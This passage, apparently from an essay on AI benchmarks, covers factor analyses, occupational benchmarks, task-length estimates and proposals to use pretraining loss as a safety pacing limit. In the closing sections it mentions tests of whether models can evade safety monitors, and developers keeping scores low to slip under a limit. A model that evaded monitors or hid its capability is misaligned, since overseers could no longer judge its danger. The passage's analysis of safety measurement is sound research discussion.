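| Information used | Variance in the hidden scores explained | Typical error, in standard deviations |
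|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors from those benchmarks | 81% | 0.43 |

The three factors predicted better than the average did, and the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. So the scores contain some useful detail that a single index leaves out, even though the structural test found only one factor.

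Zhu presents this as a disagreement between two tests of validity. The disagreement is fairly small, because with 96 configurations a second factor has to be large to pass the structural rule, while much weaker patterns can improve a prediction. The improvement also depended on the method. It appeared with linear predictions, which fitted best, but the order reversed with methods that repeatedly split the models into groups. The three factors improved predictions for the other benchmarks about as much as for the work benchmarks, so they did not capture an ability specific to paid work.

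The single average did well in both tests, which supports using an overall index for rough forecasts. But when Zhu predicted the score on one work benchmark, the eleven scores used for the prediction included the other three work benchmarks. Hiding all four would have tested more strictly whether academic scores forecast practical tasks. All twelve scores also came from the same company's tests. A researcher who predicted children's arithmetic marks from their English marks in the same examination would learn something, but not how the children would do at secondary school.

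Range restriction affects model buyers too. An average that explains 77% of the variance has a correlation of about 0.88 with the hidden scores. Suppose a buyer considers only the leading models of one season, whose averages vary a third as much as those of the whole sample. If the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.52. A ranking that easily separates this year's best model from an old one may help little in choosing among this year's top three.

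### From benchmarks to paid work

The best evidence would compare models' benchmark scores with their results in real jobs. Most of the available evidence compares them with scores on other benchmarks. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) built cheap benchmarks for individual occupations and work activities. Across ten models, the occupational benchmarks forecast GDPval scores better than general capability benchmarks did. That supports matching the test to the job, but GDPval is itself a benchmark, not a measure of results in real jobs.

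Wan and colleagues drew some of their questions from about 4.5 million conversations between people and chatbots. These conversations covered only 143 of the 2,087 work activities in the US government's list in enough depth, so they had a language model write questions for the rest in the role of workers. For the 20 activities where they could compare the two kinds of question, the resulting rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.67, so the invented questions were a useful but imperfect substitute for real ones. A language model also judged the answers, and it may score some styles of answer higher than an employer would.

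The models ranked in a similar order on most activities, which is consistent with a general factor. But the gaps between them were largest in giving technical guidance to colleagues and very small in keeping medical records or inventories. A clinic that needs help with its records could therefore choose a cheaper model with a lower overall score and probably lose little.

People also may not use a model for tasks it can do. Wan and colleagues estimated that current models could save workers substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of American occupations. Among the tasks with such savings, 79% had low recorded use of Anthropic's Claude. Privacy rules and firms' closed computer systems were major obstacles. The savings are estimates from simulated workers, but we would expect low use if a model can't access the files it needs.

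Long tasks raise a similar difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In a passage quoted by Ftrain, Anthropic compared this estimate with records from its programming tool, Claude Code, where only one in a thousand of Claude's uninterrupted turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

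The two figures are compatible, because METR's measures how long the task would take a person, and a model might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes. Real users also interrupt Claude, and it stops to ask them questions. But the comparison shows that an employer can learn little from a single task length, since a 50% success rate may be good enough for a program that a developer can test in a minute but useless for a contract that nobody will check.

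A firm doesn't need these forecasts for a job it does often. It can give several models a sample of last month's work and have its staff mark the results without knowing which model produced them. Training exposure isn't a problem in this trial if next month's work will be similar, because the firm benefits from whatever the model has practised. For new kinds of work, the firm has no past examples to test with. Results on unfamiliar problems, or after equal practice, are then more relevant than a high score on practised material, though neither has a proven record of predicting performance in paid work.

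### Scores as safety limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure for deciding when developers should slow down. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests shared limits that draw on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

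Loss avoids some of the problems of school-style benchmarks because it has no multiple-choice format to practise and no top mark to reach. In his December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards models for good results as they learn to solve problems and write code.

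Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Much of o3's gain over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. Kaplan concluded that loss sets a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, which a safety limit needs. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

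A developer could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never used the letter "Z" could still be extremely capable. It would predict ordinary text a little worse, so its higher loss would make it look safer than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be better than none, and could be part of a larger set of rules.

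According to Faisal, Kaplan proposed using three measures together: a capability index for the fully trained model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors inside the companies would check the results, including those for models the public can't use.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the capability index. It uses existing results to put many benchmarks on a single scale, so that models that took different tests can be compared. But if a developer has prepared a model for many of those tests, the model's place on the scale will rise too, which brings back the problem of exposure.

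A safety limit may give a developer a reason to want a low score, which no child had in the eleven-plus. A company whose model is close to the limit could gain by leaving out practice that would raise its score, then adding it after the test. A regulator would therefore want to know what the model could do after suitable training and with good software around it. Train-before-test suits that purpose better than comparing models as released, because it measures a model's potential. The ARC-AGI-3 games showed that software can matter as much as training.

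A general index would be a weak safety test even if nobody manipulated it. Suppose a regulator used an index that had a correlation of 0.9 with a particular danger to pick out the most dangerous fifth of models. By the same calculation as for grammar school places, the regulator would miss a quarter of those models. Missing a dangerous model could harm far more people than unfairly turning down a borderline child, so a regulator needs evidence about the particular danger.

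The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one way to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers could ask two groups of novices to carry out a safe simulation of the main steps, one group with the model and one without it. The difference between the groups' success rates estimates how much the model helps. A model might score 90% on biology questions but add little to what novices can find elsewhere, or score lower but explain one difficult step very well.

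Other dangers depend on what happens inside a company, and test scores are even less informative about these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders can't easily check such figures. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that an Anthropic report on this risk relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research.
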